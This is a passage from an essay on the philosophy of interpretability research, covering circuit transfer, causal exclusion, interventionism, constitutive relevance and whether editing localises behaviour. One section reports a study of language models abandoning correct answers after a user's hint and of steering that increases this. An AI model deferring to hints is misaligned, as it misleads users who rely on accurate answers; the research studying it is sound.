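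The largest drops came from a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's normal performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence, however, transferred in both directions every time. Checking only which parts a circuit uses can also miss a failure to transfer. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that the model can use the same attention head under a new template, but the head can work differently.

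On changes of task, two studies seem to disagree. Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box task, where 0 means no better than having no circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared six tasks in five models and found circuits that were hardly specific to their tasks. With one of its two methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. (With the other method, the gap was 5.4 points.)

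These results are compatible because Rai and colleagues tested whether the addition circuit is *sufficient* for the box task, while the other study tested whether one task's circuit is *necessary* for another task. Tasks can all need many of the same components even when no task's circuit is sufficient for the others. The results also depend on the level of detail. When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* built circuits from single neurons instead of heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits were specific to their tasks but varied from example to example. In a typical case, only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples, compared with 89% for the larger components.

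Further training can preserve a circuit while changing how much of a behavior it accounts for. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that switch away from a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, restoring eight attention heads to their values without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches, while restoring random heads reversed at most 8%. They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations without hints. The eight heads they had found in Meta's chat version still accounted for 54% to 73% of the new model's switches.

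Other evidence on training is mixed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that the same five attention heads still continued repeated sequences after a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters was trained further on a different collection of text. But *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that many connections in a Llama model's circuit for factual knowledge changed within the first pass through new data. That model had 1 billion parameters. The measure of change compares the circuit's parts, so it may overstate how much the mechanism changed.

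Gupta and colleagues also tested a steering direction. They subtracted the base model's activations from those of a fine-tuned model at one layer and added the difference to the base model. On 120 test items not used to compute the direction, the steered model followed the hint 87% of the time, against 78% for the fine-tuned model. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because 45 of the items shared a question with an item used to compute the direction, and without hints the steered model answered only 40% of the items correctly, against 79% for the fine-tuned model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should state the conditions under which their claims transfer. They cite earlier work in which a probe could read a direction accurately but steering along it did not reliably change behaviour.

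The random seed is harder to study, because a unit in one training run has no fixed counterpart in another. We could swap H1 and H3 in the equality network, along with their weights, and get a network with identical outputs in which "H1 compares the first pair" is false. Only a claim about roles, such as "some unit is active when the first input exceeds the second", could hold across seeds. A different run might also produce another value of c, and so another limit. The repeated searches in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* do not test whether a mechanism holds across seeds, since they used the same trained models each time.

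*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 study by Curt Tigges and colleagues, who found consistent circuits for the "John and Mary" task in Pythia models of different sizes. But Gupta and colleagues could reverse most of the switches in Qwen-2.5-7B by intervening on eight heads, whereas in Qwen-2.5-14B the effect was spread over more heads. The claim "a few heads make the model follow hints" is therefore less stable across model sizes than "attention heads make the model follow hints".

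### Poor explanations and narrow ones

On an interventionist account, a circuit that fails on a reworded prompt can still explain something. Woodward, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, allows that a generalisation can be invariant even if it has exceptions or holds only within a limited range. The circuit for questions about the first object can be a good explanation of how Qwen2.5-7B answers those questions. The mistake is to label it an explanation of how the model keeps track of objects in boxes, which it explains poorly.

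However, the range can't be too scattered. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a version of Galileo's law that is correct for the actual height and a few other isolated heights, but wrong everywhere in between. They deny that it explains anything, and compare it to a stopped watch that is right twice a day. They suggest that an explanatory relation should have to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. The equality network's simple rule meets this requirement at a = b = 1, because the ratio stays far below 199 when either difference changes slightly. A circuit that worked only on scattered, unrelated prompts would fail it.

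A mechanism can also seem broader than it is. Rai and colleagues extracted a single circuit from a mix of addition prompts and box prompts. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, which roughly matched or exceeded the scores of circuits extracted for each task separately. But 98% of its connections came from one or both of those separate circuits, and neither of them worked on the other's task. The single circuit resembles Franklin-Hall's long list of things that make a pigeon peck. It covers more cases only because it joins two mechanisms, and two narrow explanations would be more informative.

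Whether breadth or guidance matters more depends on the purpose. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that works for patients with one gene variant but has mixed effects on patients with another, helping some and harming others. The claim "the treatment causes recovery" covers more of the successes, but restricting it to patients with the first variant makes it safer to rely on. Similarly, someone who wants to build one safeguard for all prompts needs a broad mechanism, while someone who wants to know when the safeguard will fail needs guidance.

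### Are the weights part of the mechanism?

Whether a weight counts as part of the background or as a variable depends on the question we are asking. We hold the weights fixed when we explain how a trained network's answer depends on its input, but we treat the weight c as a variable when we ask why the equality network's limit is 199.

Experiments can show which weights matter to a given question. In the chat model's hint-following heads, Gupta and colleagues replaced some of the weights that help determine where each head attends and what it outputs with the base model's weights. The chat model followed hints about as often as before. To check the method, they copied a fine-tuned model's early layers into a base model, which made it follow hints more often. The copied head weights therefore don't explain why the base and chat models differ in how often they follow hints, although the heads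 help explain why each model follows them.

The team then looked at the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, which made hints more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models, they ran the versions from before and after this stage with each other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For hints that suggest an answer, this moved the effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. For this contrast, then, the relevant change lies largely in how the middle layers direct attention. (In one of the models, swapping some random sets of layers that included a later, important layer had a similar effect, so the change may also act through that layer.)

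### Depth across many networks

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, applies the theory of depth to explainable AI, the attempt to make automated decisions understandable. Buijsman argues that a network's own function is not the best explanation of the network, although it is correct for every input and so would seem best if judged by how many what-if questions it answers. The function's variables, such as the colours of single pixels, are too fine-grained, and it applies to only one network.

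The second reason leads Buijsman to treat the network itself as a variable. One image classifier recognised the tench, a fish, by the fingers in the photograph. A good explanation is that fingers and tench appeared together in the training data, so relying on fingers was the easiest way to improve accuracy. The same generalisation can explain why a hiring system rejects women who apply for engineering jobs. Buijsman would measure the accuracy of such a generalisation by its average squared error over all inputs and all the networks it covers.

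This looks like the kind of generality that Hitchcock and Woodward reject, since it concerns other systems. Buijsman replies that training on slightly different photographs would have produced a different network, so facts about other networks answer a what-if question about this one. The reply works for networks that a change in the training could have produced, but less well for unrelated ones. Buijsman accepts that the other networks should be relevant and leaves open how to define relevance. The relevant networks are clear for the formula (1 + c)/(1 − c), which covers exactly those that differ from the equality network in one weight. The explanation of the tench classifier covers far more networks, but it doesn't predict how strongly any of them will rely on fingers.

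## Whether features cause anything that neurons do not

When researchers suppressed a language model's features for Texas and activated features for California instead, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This suggests that the Texas features caused the original answer. But a feature is only a pattern in the activations of a layer's neurons, and those activations already determine what the rest of the network computes, which raises the question of whether features cause anything that neurons do not. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about beliefs and brain cells.

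### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim's *causal exclusion argument* targets the view that mental states are distinct from brain states but still cause behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents it as four principles that are each plausible but seem to contradict one another. With features in place of mental states and neuron activations in place of brain states, they are:

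1. Features cause some outputs.
2. Every output has a sufficient cause in the neuron activations.
3. Features are distinct from neuron activations.
4. An event has at most one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is overdetermined.

The exception in the fourth principle is for independent processes that coincide, such as a dropped match and a bolt of lightning that set fire to the same house. A feature and its neurons aren't independent, because features *supervene* on activations, which means that a feature cannot change unless some activation changes. We therefore have to give up one of the four principles. Kim concluded that mental properties either reduce to physical ones or cause nothing. (It doesn't help to say that a feature is only a partial cause, because on a stronger reading of the fourth principle, an event with one sufficient cause has no other causes at all.)

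The second principle is more secure for a network than for a brain, because anyone can check it by running the program forward from the stored activations. In the case of brains, it rests on conservation laws and the success of neuroscience.

The third principle is easier to question. The usual argument for it is that one mental state can have different physical bases. Humans and sharks can both be hungry, although different neural activity underlies their hunger, so hunger is not identical to either kind of activity. Similarly, in the equality network, the first pair can be unequal because H1 is 1 or because H2 is 1. But we could still identify "the first pair is unequal" with a function of both units together. This gives up the third principle, so the feature and the activations are no longer rival causes.

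Kim's argument applies to neurons as well as features. A neuron's activation is a number, and different chips can store the same number as different patterns of electric charge. By Kim's reasoning, the charges would exclude the neuron as a cause, just as the neurons would exclude the feature. Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, reports that philosophers generally count this kind of generalisation as an objection to Kim, since it would mean that no composite object has any effects. So the argument cannot show that neurons are causes while features are not.

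Interventionists usually reject the fourth principle. Woodward's minimal criterion asks only whether some intervention on X would change Y, and two variables can both meet it. On the input 1, 0, 0, 0, changing H1 changes the equality network's answer, and so does changing whether the first pair is unequal. (List and Menzies instead use proportionality to decide which of the two is the cause.)

### Baumgartner's argument from the definition of an intervention

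Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, argues that interventionism leads to exclusion anyway, because of how Woodward originally defined an intervention. Applied to a feature F and an output Y, the argument is:

1. F causes Y only if an intervention on F with respect to Y is possible.
2. Such an intervention must be independent of every cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing F.
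3. The neuron activations are a cause of this kind.
4. F supervenes on the activations, so whatever changes F also changes them.
5. Therefore no intervention on F is possible, and F does not cause Y.

In the equality network, let F be a = H1 + H2. We cannot change a without changing H1 or H2, each of which is another cause of Y. Leaving H1 and H2 out of the causal model does not avoid this problem, because the second step covers all causes of Y, including those the model omits. This is the more radical view mentioned earlier, on which every change to a feature is fat-handed.

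Baumgartner does not accept the conclusion, and holds that scientific investigation should settle whether higher-level properties have such effects. Since the argument is valid, either interventionism needs to change or higher-level properties are reducible after all. But Baumgartner argues that the obvious changes to interventionism would make such causes possible without giving us a way to test for them. An experiment that changes a feature always changes neurons too, so we would see the same result if only the neurons had an effect.

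### Woodward's revision

Woodward replies in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011, final version 2015) that exclusion arguments hold the wrong things fixed. In a drug trial, it makes sense to hold the patients' exercise fixed, because exercise can stay the same while the drug varies. But a feature cannot vary unless some activations change, so it makes no sense to hold them all fixed. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), Woodward adds that an intervention on a higher-level variable changes its lower-level basis at the same time, and that we should not treat this basis as a confounder.

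As Blanchard explains, Woodward supports this by treating a common cause as something that acts on its effects by separate routes. Atmospheric pressure affects both the barometer and the storm, and we can break the barometer without stopping the storm. A feature cannot be separated in this way from the activations that make it up.

The revised definition keeps the four conditions on an intervention but adds an exemption to the last two. An intervention on X may now affect Y through X's *supervenience base*, and it need not be independent of the variables in that base. A variable belongs to the base if it is part of a smallest set on which X supervenes. (Woodward describes these changes informally, so this wording follows a reconstruction by Baumgartner that Blanchard adapts.) The exemption also covers variables tied to X by definition, as total cholesterol is tied to its components.

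This exemption does not cover every fat-handed manipulation. To change a, we may change H1 or H2, but not H3 or H4, so copying all four hidden units from another run is still not a valid test of the first pair. Or suppose the same neurons carry both the number of a noun and the tense of a verb. A researcher may change those neurons to edit the feature for number, but tense is not part of that feature's base, so an edit that also changes the tense is still confounded.

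### Blanchard's dilemma

Blanchard argues that this exemption is too generous. Suppose a court finds a defendant guilty only if all three judges vote to convict. Voting to convict makes the first judge nervous, whatever the other two do. The court's verdict supervenes on the three votes, so an intervention on the verdict may change any of them. Some interventions change the first judge's vote, and therefore whether that judge is nervous. Under the revised definition, the verdict therefore counts as a cause of the nervousness, even if the judge doesn't know the verdict.

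If interventions on a whole must leave its parts unchanged, the whole causes nothing. If they may change its parts, we can credit the whole with effects that only one part causes. Blanchard calls the first problem exclusion and the second over-inclusion.

We can reproduce the case of the judge by adding a second output to the equality network, Z = H1, which shows whether x1 is greater than x2. Making the first pair unequal by raising H1 changes Z, so the revised definition counts "the first pair is unequal" as a cause of Z, even though only H1 affects Z. The same mistake could occur in a large model if a feature involves a hundred neurons and one of them has an effect of its own. Amplifying the feature would produce that effect, and a researcher might attribute it to the feature.

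Blanchard considers two other ways to amend interventionism. Thomas Polger and colleagues proposed in 2018 that we judge interventions relative to a chosen set of variables. If that set may leave out the individual votes, the verdict again counts as a cause of the nervousness. If it must include them, wholes again cause nothing, because we cannot vary the verdict and the votes independently, as another of their rules requires.

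In 2020, Lei Zhong proposed holding the *actual* basis of a property at "absent" and bringing the property about in another way. In the equality network, this means holding H1 at 0 and making the first pair unequal through H2. The answer still changes but Z does not, which is the right result for both outputs. However, to test whether a whole or its parts caused an effect, the model must include all the parts. Fixing all of them leaves no other way to change the whole, so Zhong's proposal then leads back to exclusion.

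In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward uses a stricter requirement, which counts a higher-level variable as a cause only if all, or almost all, of the ways of setting it to a given value have the same effect. The verdict fails this test as a cause of the first judge's nervousness, because changing it to "not guilty" stops the nervousness if the first vote changes but not if only another vote does. "The first pair is unequal" fails the test as a cause of Z but passes it as a cause of the network's answer.

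A strict version of the test also rules out many everyday causes. Blanchard raises a similar problem for proportionality, noting that firing a gun at close range does not always kill the victim, yet we still say that a shot caused a death. Weakening the requirement to "almost all" leaves open how many exceptions are too many. Blanchard regards the dilemma as unresolved and suggests looking for a principled account of when an intervention on a whole may change its parts.

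### Specifying which neurons may move

Standard causal models cannot include the variable *a* alongside H1 and H2, because they let us set all three independently, and no network could have H1 = 0, H2 = 0 and *a* = 1. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) removes this limitation. It adds constraints that specify which combinations of values are possible, and an operation that *disconnects* a variable from the rule that normally determines it. A disconnected variable can take any value the constraints allow.

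Suppose we run the equality network on 0, 0, 0, 0, with the constraint a = H1 + H2, and set a to 1.

| Disconnected units | Possible values of H1, H2 | Answer | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | no solution | no solution |
| H1 | 1, 0 | different | 1 |
| H2 | 0, 1 | different | 0 |
| both | any two that add up to 1 | different | depends on H1 |

If neither unit is disconnected, both stay at 0 and the constraint fails. This case corresponds to Baumgartner's argument, in which the neurons must keep their current values. Disconnecting both units makes the intervention ambiguous, like lowering total cholesterol without saying which kind. The ambiguity matters for Z but not for the answer.

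Beckers and colleagues give a geometrical example relevant to features defined as directions. We can move a point to a new horizontal position while keeping its height, its direction from the origin or its distance from the origin fixed, and each choice puts the point in a different place. A researcher who increases one coordinate of an activation must likewise decide whether to hold the other coordinates fixed or preserve the activation's length. The formalism makes this decision explicit but does not determine which option is appropriate.

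### Conditional irrelevance

Whether a feature can stand in for its neurons in an explanation depends on whether the remaining detail matters. Woodward defines the relevant relation in *Explanatory autonomy*. Let X be a set of higher-level variables, L a set of lower-level ones, and E the effect. L is *conditionally irrelevant* to E, given X, if:

- some interventions on X change E;
- some interventions on L change E;
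- once X has a given value, no intervention on L that is consistent with this value changes E.

The forces inside an atomic nucleus, for example, matter to chemistry because without them there would be no stable atoms. But they matter to a chemist only through a few variables, such as the mass and charge of the nucleus. Given those values, further detail about the inside of the nucleus makes no difference to chemical behaviour.

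Conditional irrelevance is a stronger condition than having several possible bases, because it requires that the differences between those bases make no difference to E. The verdict "not guilty" has seven possible bases, since seven combinations of votes produce it, but they don't all have the same effect on the first judge.

The equality network meets the condition exactly. Changing H1 can change the answer, and so can changing whether the first pair is unequal. But once the first pair is unequal, it makes no difference whether H1 or H2 is active. In both cases, Y is 0.01 if the second pair is equal and −1.98 if it is unequal. We tested this earlier by copying both H1 and H2 from a run on 1, 0, 0, 0 into a run on 0, 1, 0, 0, which changed the active unit but not the answer.

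The two-valued variable is too coarse outside the states that 0s and 1s produce. If the second pair is unequal and we set H1 to 0.001 and H2 to 0, the first pair still counts as unequal, but the answer becomes "different" because b is now 1,000 times a. Using the number a instead solves this. H1 and H2 affect Y only through their sum, a, so how that sum is divided between them makes no difference to Y. Neither variable is enough for the extra output Z.

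Conditional irrelevance also partly answers Blanchard. An intervention on a whole may change its parts in any way that produces the chosen value, as long as the effect is the same whichever way is used. But this covers only the clear cases and doesn't explain why an ordinary cause such as a gunshot still counts as a cause when the details do affect the outcome.

### Testing a feature in a large model

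To test a feature for Texas in this way, we would first show that changing it changes the model's answer. Then we would hold its value fixed and vary the neuron activations that make it up. For example, we could choose prompts that mention Dallas, Houston and San Antonio and activate the feature equally strongly, then swap those neuron activations between the prompts. If the model still answered "Austin" with the same probability, this would be evidence that the neuron-level differences are irrelevant to that answer, given the feature.

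We should not swap the whole layer, because it also carries other information the answer depends on, such as whether the question asks for a capital or a governor. A claim about one feature should therefore list the other features we hold fixed.

We can test all of a sparse autoencoder's features together by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This keeps the features it found and removes only the part of the activations that they leave out. Any change in the output shows that the omitted part matters. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that it doesn't matter, because removing that part is only one of very many ways to change it.

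Conditional irrelevance will often hold only roughly. Woodward accepts this, and allows us to explain an effect with higher-level variables if the exceptions are rare or lie outside the range we care about. For instance, the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas fix its large-scale behaviour for almost all arrangements of its molecules. But exceptions that are rare among ordinary prompts may be common among prompts designed to make the model fail, so a report of approximate irrelevance should name the set of prompts it covers.

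When exceptions matter, an explanation that cites both features and neurons can be better than one that cites only features or only neurons. Woodward expects facts about neurons to improve many psychological explanations without replacing them. Similarly, we could explain a network's output by citing a feature and two neurons whose effects the feature doesn't capture. If too many neurons have to be cited separately, no feature-level explanation is available. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff called the corresponding situation in physics "model chaos", in which we would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to understand the bulldozer.

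Even perfect conditional irrelevance shows only that an explanation citing the feature loses nothing relevant to the effect. It does not give the feature any causal power beyond that of its neurons. Woodward claims only that the higher-level explanation is no worse than the lower-level one.

### Causal emergence

Erik Hoel defends a stronger claim. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, describe *causal emergence* as the case in which a causal relationship is stronger at a larger scale than at the smaller scale beneath it. The measure that first identified such cases is *effective information*. We set the cause to each of its possible values equally often and calculate how much this tells us about the effect:

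EI = H(E) − average of H(E | c).

H(E) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the effect before we know which value we set, and H(E | c) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the value was c.

Take the equality network with its second pair equal. The two units H1 and H2 have four combinations of 0 and 1, if we include (1, 1), which no input produces. Only (0, 0) leads to "same". If we set each state a quarter of the time, the answer is "different" three quarters of the time, so

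H(E) = ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81.

The state fully determines the answer, so H(E | c) is always 0, and the effective information is 0.81 bits. If we replace the four states with two, "any active" and "none", and set each half the time, the two answers are equally common and the effective information is 1 bit. By this measure, the coarse variable has the stronger causal relationship with the answer.

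Comolatti and Hoel trace such gains to two properties. *Determinism* is high if each cause reliably leads to one effect, and *degeneracy* is high if many causes lead to the same effect. The equality network is perfectly deterministic at both scales, so its whole gain comes from lower degeneracy. They also write that the smaller scale gives the better causal description in systems with no uncertainty at that scale. The network is consistent with this only if "uncertainty" includes not knowing which state produced a given answer.

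The coarse variable does not always have more effective information than the neurons. With the extra unit K from the earlier example, the state (1, 1) leads to "same", so two of the four neuron states lead to each answer and their effective information rises to 1 bit. "Any active" now covers states with different effects. If we set it by choosing among its three states at random, the coarse variable has only 0.46 bits.

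### Where the extra information comes from

Eberhardt and Lee, and separately the philosopher Joe Dewhurst, object that the gain comes from changing how often each state is set. We set (0, 0) a quarter of the time in the four-state calculation but half the time in the two-state one. The next table keeps the frequencies the same at both scales.

| How often we set the states | Bits from the four states | Bits from "any active" or "none" |
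|---|---|---|
| all four equally often | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| (0, 0) half the time, the other three a sixth each | 1 | 1 |
| as often as the sixteen inputs produce them | 1 | 1 |

The claim of causal emergence relied on comparing 0.81 bits in the top row with 1 bit in the row below it. The gain disappears when the same frequencies are used for both, because a variable that the activations determine can then never carry more information about the effect than they do. It carries exactly as much when the remaining detail is conditionally irrelevant, as it is here.

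Eberhardt and Lee also object that the averaging can hide ambiguity. Suppose noise made (1, 1) lead to "different" only nine times in ten, while the other states kept their effects. Setting "any active" would then be ambiguous, because its result would depend on which units we activated. The coarse variable would conceal this difference but still have higher effective information than the fine-grained one, at 0.89 bits against 0.73.

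Comolatti and Hoel answer doubts about effective information by showing that more than a dozen measures of causation display causal emergence. One of them, from the philosopher Ellery Eells, is the probability of the effect with a cause minus its probability without that cause. If we treat the four states as equally likely, (1, 0) scores 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, because two of the other three states also lead to "different". "Any active" scores 1 − 0 = 1.

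Making the frequencies equal does not remove this gain. If (0, 0) occurs half the time and the other states a sixth each, (1, 0) still scores only 0.6, so the objection about frequencies does not apply to every measure. But (1, 0) scores lower because we are comparing it with other states that also lead to "different". If we compare it with (0, 0) alone, it also scores 1. The lower score therefore reflects a failure of proportionality, since (1, 0) is more specific than the answer requires, and not a lack of causal power.

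Marrow, Michaud and Hoel applied effective information to neural networks in 2020. They set a layer's inputs uniformly at random, measured how much information passed through the layer's connections, and tracked this measure during training. These inputs can put a layer into states that no data would produce, so the results reflect what the connections could transmit more than what they do transmit on real inputs. In 2025 Hoel revised the theory to divide a system's causal contributions among several scales instead of looking for the single best one. The revised theory still relies on determinism and a counterpart of degeneracy, so its results depend on how often we set each state.

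### Groups of neurons as causes

In 2021, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison used simulated frogs to make a different argument against reductionism. The frogs jump left or right to catch a bug on that side, and jump over a large predator that looks like two bugs joined together. One species has three central neurons, one of which detects the predator. Another species behaves the same way with only two, a left-bug detector and a right-bug detector, which both fire when the predator appears.

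If we look for the cause of each neuron's firing separately, we find the predator among the causes in the three-neuron frog. In the two-neuron frog, we find only the predator's left and right halves, although this frog avoids predators just as well. We also cannot distinguish the two-neuron frog from two one-neuron frogs that sit side by side and escape by leaping apart. The researchers conclude that two neurons together can have causes and effects that neither has alone, even though knowing how each neuron works is enough to predict what the frog will do.

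An interventionist can accept the example but describe it differently. When only one of the two neurons fires, the frog usually makes the matching jump, but when both fire, it is certain to jump over the predator. The effect of one neuron therefore depends on the other, which is not true of two separate frogs. We can discover this dependence by changing the neurons together as well as one at a time. The argument succeeds against a reductionist who considers only single neurons, but not against one who also considers their combined effects.

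## Finding what makes a difference and finding a mechanism

Changing neurons one at a time and in groups shows which ones an output depends on, but not how they produce it. The new mechanists, a group of philosophers who work mainly on biology and neuroscience, think an explanation has to describe how a result is produced. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Machamer, Darden and Craver define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one.

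Rabiza (2024) explains these terms and applies them to neural networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. Entities are the parts, activities are what the parts do, and organisation is the arrangement that lets them produce the phenomenon together. A mechanistic explanation shows how each stage affects the next. A part can itself be a mechanism with smaller parts, so researchers have to stop somewhere, usually at parts considered unproblematic in their field.

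In the equality network, the entities are the units. Their activities are subtracting one number from another and turning negative results into zero. They are organised so that H1 and H2 receive the first pair, H3 and H4 receive the second, and the output compares the two sums. Four ablations would establish that H1, H2, H3 and H4 each make a difference to the answer, but someone who knew only this would not know that H1 and H2 receive the same pair.

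### Craver's test for parts

A phenomenon can depend on things outside the mechanism that produces it. People cannot recall words if their hearts stop, but the heart isn't part of the mechanism of recall. A component of the mechanism is called *constitutively relevant* to the phenomenon.

Carl Craver proposed a test for this in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). As *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises it, the component must be part of the whole, and the component and the phenomenon must be *mutually manipulable*. An ideal intervention on the component must change the phenomenon (the bottom-up half), and an ideal intervention on the phenomenon must change the component (the top-down half). The heart fails the top-down half because it beats in much the same way whether or not someone is recalling words.

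We can apply the test to the equality network after adding two units. The first, K = max(0, H1 + H2 − 1), is the hidden pathway from an earlier example, and we subtract it from Y. The second, R, copies x1 but has no outgoing connections. Each input is 0 or 1.

| Unit | Can changing the unit change the answer? | Does the unit change when we give the network a different comparison? | Part of the mechanism? |
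|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | yes | yes | yes |
| K | yes | no | no |
| R | no | yes | no |

A researcher who only overwrites activations would include K, because setting it to 1 on the input 1, 0, 0, 0 changes the answer from "different" to "same". A researcher who only records activations, as in probing, would include R. The two halves together exclude both K and R.

The test also excludes the backup network's B, which is silent on every input as long as A works. Excluding B is right if we want to explain how the network normally produces its "yes".

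### The trouble with the top-down half

An ideal intervention on the phenomenon could affect H1 only through the phenomenon. But the phenomenon here is the network's comparison of two pairs, and H1's activity is part of that comparison. When we change x1 from 0 to 1, the new input reaches H1 directly, not through the comparison as a whole, so the top-down half relies on a fat-handed intervention.

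In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that this leaves Craver with two bad options under Woodward's original theory. Either nothing is ever constitutively relevant to anything, or being a part of a mechanism is a way of causing what the mechanism does. Their argument is related to Baumgartner's exclusion argument about features. They adapt Woodward's theory to avoid both results, but find that under the adapted theory no experiment could provide evidence that a part is constitutively relevant.

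Their remedy is to treat the fat-handedness itself as indirect evidence. If every known way of changing the phenomenon also changes some of its parts, a good explanation is that those parts make it up. Şerban and Holm discuss a later version of this idea, No De-Coupling, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*. On that account, we infer constitution because it best explains why nobody can separate the phenomenon from its components. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* also uses fat-handed interventions to make sense of Craver's test without any causation between levels.

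Craver's own repair, proposed with Glennan and Povich in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, is simpler. It keeps the two kinds of experiment but reinterprets them. In the top-down experiment, researchers intervene on the mechanism's input and detect a change in the component. In the bottom-up experiment, they intervene on the component and detect a change in the mechanism's output. Together, the experiments show that the component lies causally between input and output.

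This suits neural networks well, because both experiments are ordinary interventions. Activation patching combines them by recording how a component responds to a different input and then writing that response into another run. But dependence isn't always transitive, as we saw when reversing an unequal pair, so a claim that a component lies between input and output should specify which change in the input it concerns.

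Even with a complete set of such results, we would know only which parts belong to the mechanism, not what each part does. Researchers have often relied on less, taking a successful edit as evidence that a behaviour happens at the place they edited.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Kevin Meng and colleagues traced factual recall to the early-to-middle MLP layers of language models. They used this result to choose which layers to edit with ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing one weight matrix. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

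Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. To trace a fact, they repeated the noise experiment of Meng's team, restoring five MLP layers at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability returned. To edit it, they made the model give a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit as

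(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the false answer.

Tracing effects did little to predict edit success. If tracing showed where to edit a fact, edits to a layer would work best on the facts that tracing locates there. But at layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

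ROME almost always succeeded, which is one reason for caution because it left tracing little variation to predict. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But the result also held for other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where the layer explained much less of the variation on average (58.5%). Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points, and it helped most when the edit, like the tracing, used a noisy version of the subject.

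Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is wrong. They think it answers a different question, namely where the model carries the information during a run, whereas an editor wants to know where a change would be most effective. They suggest that many layers *could* store a fact and that some happen to do so, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. (They add that this would be surprising, because swapping layers in a transformer badly damages it.)

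The equality network shows how the two questions differ. We can make it answer "same" to every pair by setting all four hidden units to zero. Subtracting 0.02 from Y has the same effect, because Y is never above 0.01, but the network doesn't compare the pairs at Y.

### Optimised edits at random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the inference by editing activations. They started from an existing method for making a model more truthful. It trains a probe on each attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones, and picks the heads with the most accurate probes. It then adds a vector to each chosen head's activation, in the direction from the head's average activation for false answers to its average for true ones.

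They applied it to 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong. The score was the product of how truthful and how informative the answers were. Editing the chosen heads worked much better than editing 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looked like strong evidence that the chosen heads were special.

However, the same activations had been used both to choose the heads and to compute the vectors, so a head with a poor probe may have received a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit to each set of heads by training it to raise the probability of true answers relative to false ones. The trained edit to the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning with no restriction on which heads to change, and edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time.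 Five of these edits also matched the unrestricted fine-tuning, though none of the five heads had an accurate probe.

Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence of where a behavior is located. A claim that truthfulness is located in certain attention heads implies a contrast with other heads, which an experiment that edits only the chosen heads does not test. Comparing them with random heads is also not enough if the edits at the random heads are worse for an unrelated reason.

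The experiment does not show that truthfulness is spread evenly over the network. A trained edit can add a new mechanism instead of changing an existing one, so what it makes a head do may differ from what the head normally does. The edits changed only the chosen heads, but the strength of each edit depended on all 32 heads in the same layer, so an edit at a random head could use information that other heads carry. The heads with accurate probes also did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, which led Wang and Veitch to suggest that these heads might matter to what the model "knows" even if they are not special for controlling what it writes.

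The result therefore counts more against using trained edits to locate a behaviour than against patching in activations from another run. Patching gives researchers much less freedom, because the network itself produced the values they insert.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists had already worried about similar inferences. In 2002 Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. Brown (2014) retells the joke in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. An engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram, but a biologist would get a hundred radios, snip one transistor in each, and see what happened.

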